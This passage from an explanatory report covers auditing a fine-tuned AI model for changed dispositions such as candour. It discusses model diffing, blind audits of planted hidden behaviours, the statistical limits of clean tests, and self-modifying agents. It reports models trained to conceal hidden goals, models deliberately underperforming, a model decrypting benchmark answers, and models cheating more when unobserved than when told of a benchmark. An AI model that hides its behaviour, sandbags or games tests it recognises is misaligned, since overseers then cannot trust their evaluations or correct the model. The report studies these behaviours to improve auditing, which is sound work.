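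More elaborate methods aren't always better. The method in *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) found the internal directions responsible for the new behaviour in ten fine-tuned models, but it only matched methods that don't use sparse autoencoders. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model comparing two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

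Some changes are designed to be hard to find. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a small Qwen model to behave differently when a hidden trigger appeared, and compared methods of detecting that behaviour. The best method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and every method failed on some versions of the model. Two results looked like successful detections, but matched controls produced them too, so the company also needs its control when checking for hidden changes.

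Internal comparisons work best alongside tests of behaviour. In Kaplan's experiment, readings of the model's activations moved steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, while the answers the model gave with reasoning turned on hardly changed. A tester who saw the readings would have had reason to look further, but couldn't have told from them whether the change was large enough to harm anyone.

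### Can auditors find a disposition they don't know about?

In a blind audit, one team plants a disposition in a model and another tries to discover it. This measures how good the auditors and their tools are, which helps the company decide how much to trust an audit that finds nothing.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

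The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had been trained most strongly not to admit it. The success rate on these models averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

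The investigator sometimes had the evidence and still missed the planted behaviour. In one case, a tool's summaries showed a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator took this for sycophancy. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model might do better.

Human auditors have had mixed results too. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that their success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. Kocher and colleagues describe another 2025 game in which auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

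Unlike most of these auditors, the company in the candour example has the training data and the old model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, show how to use an earlier version. They trained copies of the original model on the answers that AuditBench models with a hidden behaviour gave to ordinary questions. The copies learned about the hidden behaviour more readily than they learned to conceal it. From only three answers to direct questions, a blind auditor identified at least the subject of the behaviour 78% of the time in the copies, compared with 38% in the AuditBench models.

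### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose the company tests the new model 3,000 times for a serious failure, such as claiming that broken code works, and never sees one. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

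Even the 0.1% limit depends on favourable assumptions. If the 3,000 prompts are 500 questions, each worded six ways, the limit could be as high as 0.6%. If the model that marks the answers misses half the failures, the limit doubles.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose the model hides its mistakes whenever a user mentions a lawsuit, which happens in one conversation in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 97% chance of containing none that mention a lawsuit, but a million conversations would contain about ten that do. If the testers write their own prompts and never mention lawsuits, more tests won't reveal the problem. So the company should look for triggers deliberately, using the training data and the model's internals as guides.

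### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank them correctly 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model in each commercial family did best. These results measure whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they think about this or act on it unasked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds that test prompts could be told apart from real ones using the activations of each of the six models it examined.

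Some models act on signs that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research test and decrypted the answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's newest public model a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice tested only one task, over a couple of days, and calls the result very tentative.

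*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits found a link in the model's internals between awareness of being tested and something the model chose to do. This happened in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% with Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests isn't enough to detect this awareness, since Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 didn't always put it into words.

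Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real tasks. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Giving it the right objective and giving it a wrong one moved its score substantially in opposite directions.

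So 3,000 clean tests put an upper limit on the failure rate only in situations the model treats like those tests. The company can reduce this problem by including real conversations, with users' permission, and checking whether the model is as candid in them as in the tests. If its candour differs, the real conversations should count for more. Sometimes testing can't settle the matter. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

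### Why a proof can't replace the tests

A proof can cover every possible input, which no number of tests can do. Machine-checked proofs are now practical for some properties of software, such as a program never writing outside its own memory. Engineers can state that property exactly, and a computer can then check each step of the proof.

Nobody has a statement like that for candour. It would have to define, for every conversation the model could have, what a user would want to know, what counts as telling them and which omissions are merely tactful. The company could instead try to prove something simpler, for example that the reply always contains the word "failed" when a code test fails. But the proof would still hold for a model that misled users by writing that nothing important had failed.

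Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. For example, engineers might prove that the new model cannot alter the company's stored copy of the old one.

### After the company accepts the change

Later training can undo a change of values or alter its effects, so the company should repeat the tests after each round of training and whenever it changes the system prompt, the tools or the amount of reasoning. Kaplan describes a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The company also needs some new questions each time, because a test is no longer held out once it has been used to choose between versions.

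Meanwhile, the company keeps the old version in case it needs to restore it. If the system has memory and tools, the company saves those along with the weights and the system prompt. It should also practise restoring the old version before it needs to, and decide in advance when it would go back. One reason might be that the model reveals one user's private information to another in the name of candour.

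### When the AI makes the change itself

All these checks become harder to trust if the model proposes the change, trains itself and judges the result. An AI system can also try many versions quickly. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People outside the system should therefore write the final tests and keep the questions hidden from it, as the human researchers did when automated researchers trained other models. They should also count every attempt, including abandoned ones.

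The model's description of itself can't be relied on either, because, as Kaplan points out, it comes from the same weights that may have changed. An imperfect outside judge can still detect a change, since any bias that affects its ratings of the old and new versions equally cancels out in the comparison. It fails only if the change is entirely of a kind it can't detect.

Comparing the old and new models requires the same judge for both. Suppose the old model rates 70% of its own answers as candid and 60% of the new model's. The edit has also made the new model a more lenient judge, so it rates 75% of its own answers as candid. If each model judges itself, candor appears to rise by 5 points, although it fell by 10 points by the old model's standard.

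Using a saved copy of the old model as the judge would avoid this, but the copy would still have the old model's flaws. A judge from another developer is less likely to share them. Prasanna and colleagues found that a hidden behaviour passed from one model to another through answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had removed every answer that openly showed it. The effect was much weaker when the two models had different origins. The company should therefore avoid training the judge on the edited model's answers, especially if both come from the same base model. Models from different companies may still have learned similar habits from similar data, so people should also read some of the answers.

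The AI system can recommend a change, but someone else should approve it and control the saved copy, because a damaging edit could also affect whether the system decides to undo it.

People can't review every change if an agent updates its memory or tools many times a day. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested AI auditors that read the changes such agents make to their own harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. A small model trained as an auditor tended to flag too much, so it is better suited to choosing which changes people should review than to deciding which to accept. Reviewing only the flagged changes would save time, but any change the auditor missed would take effect without a person seeing it.
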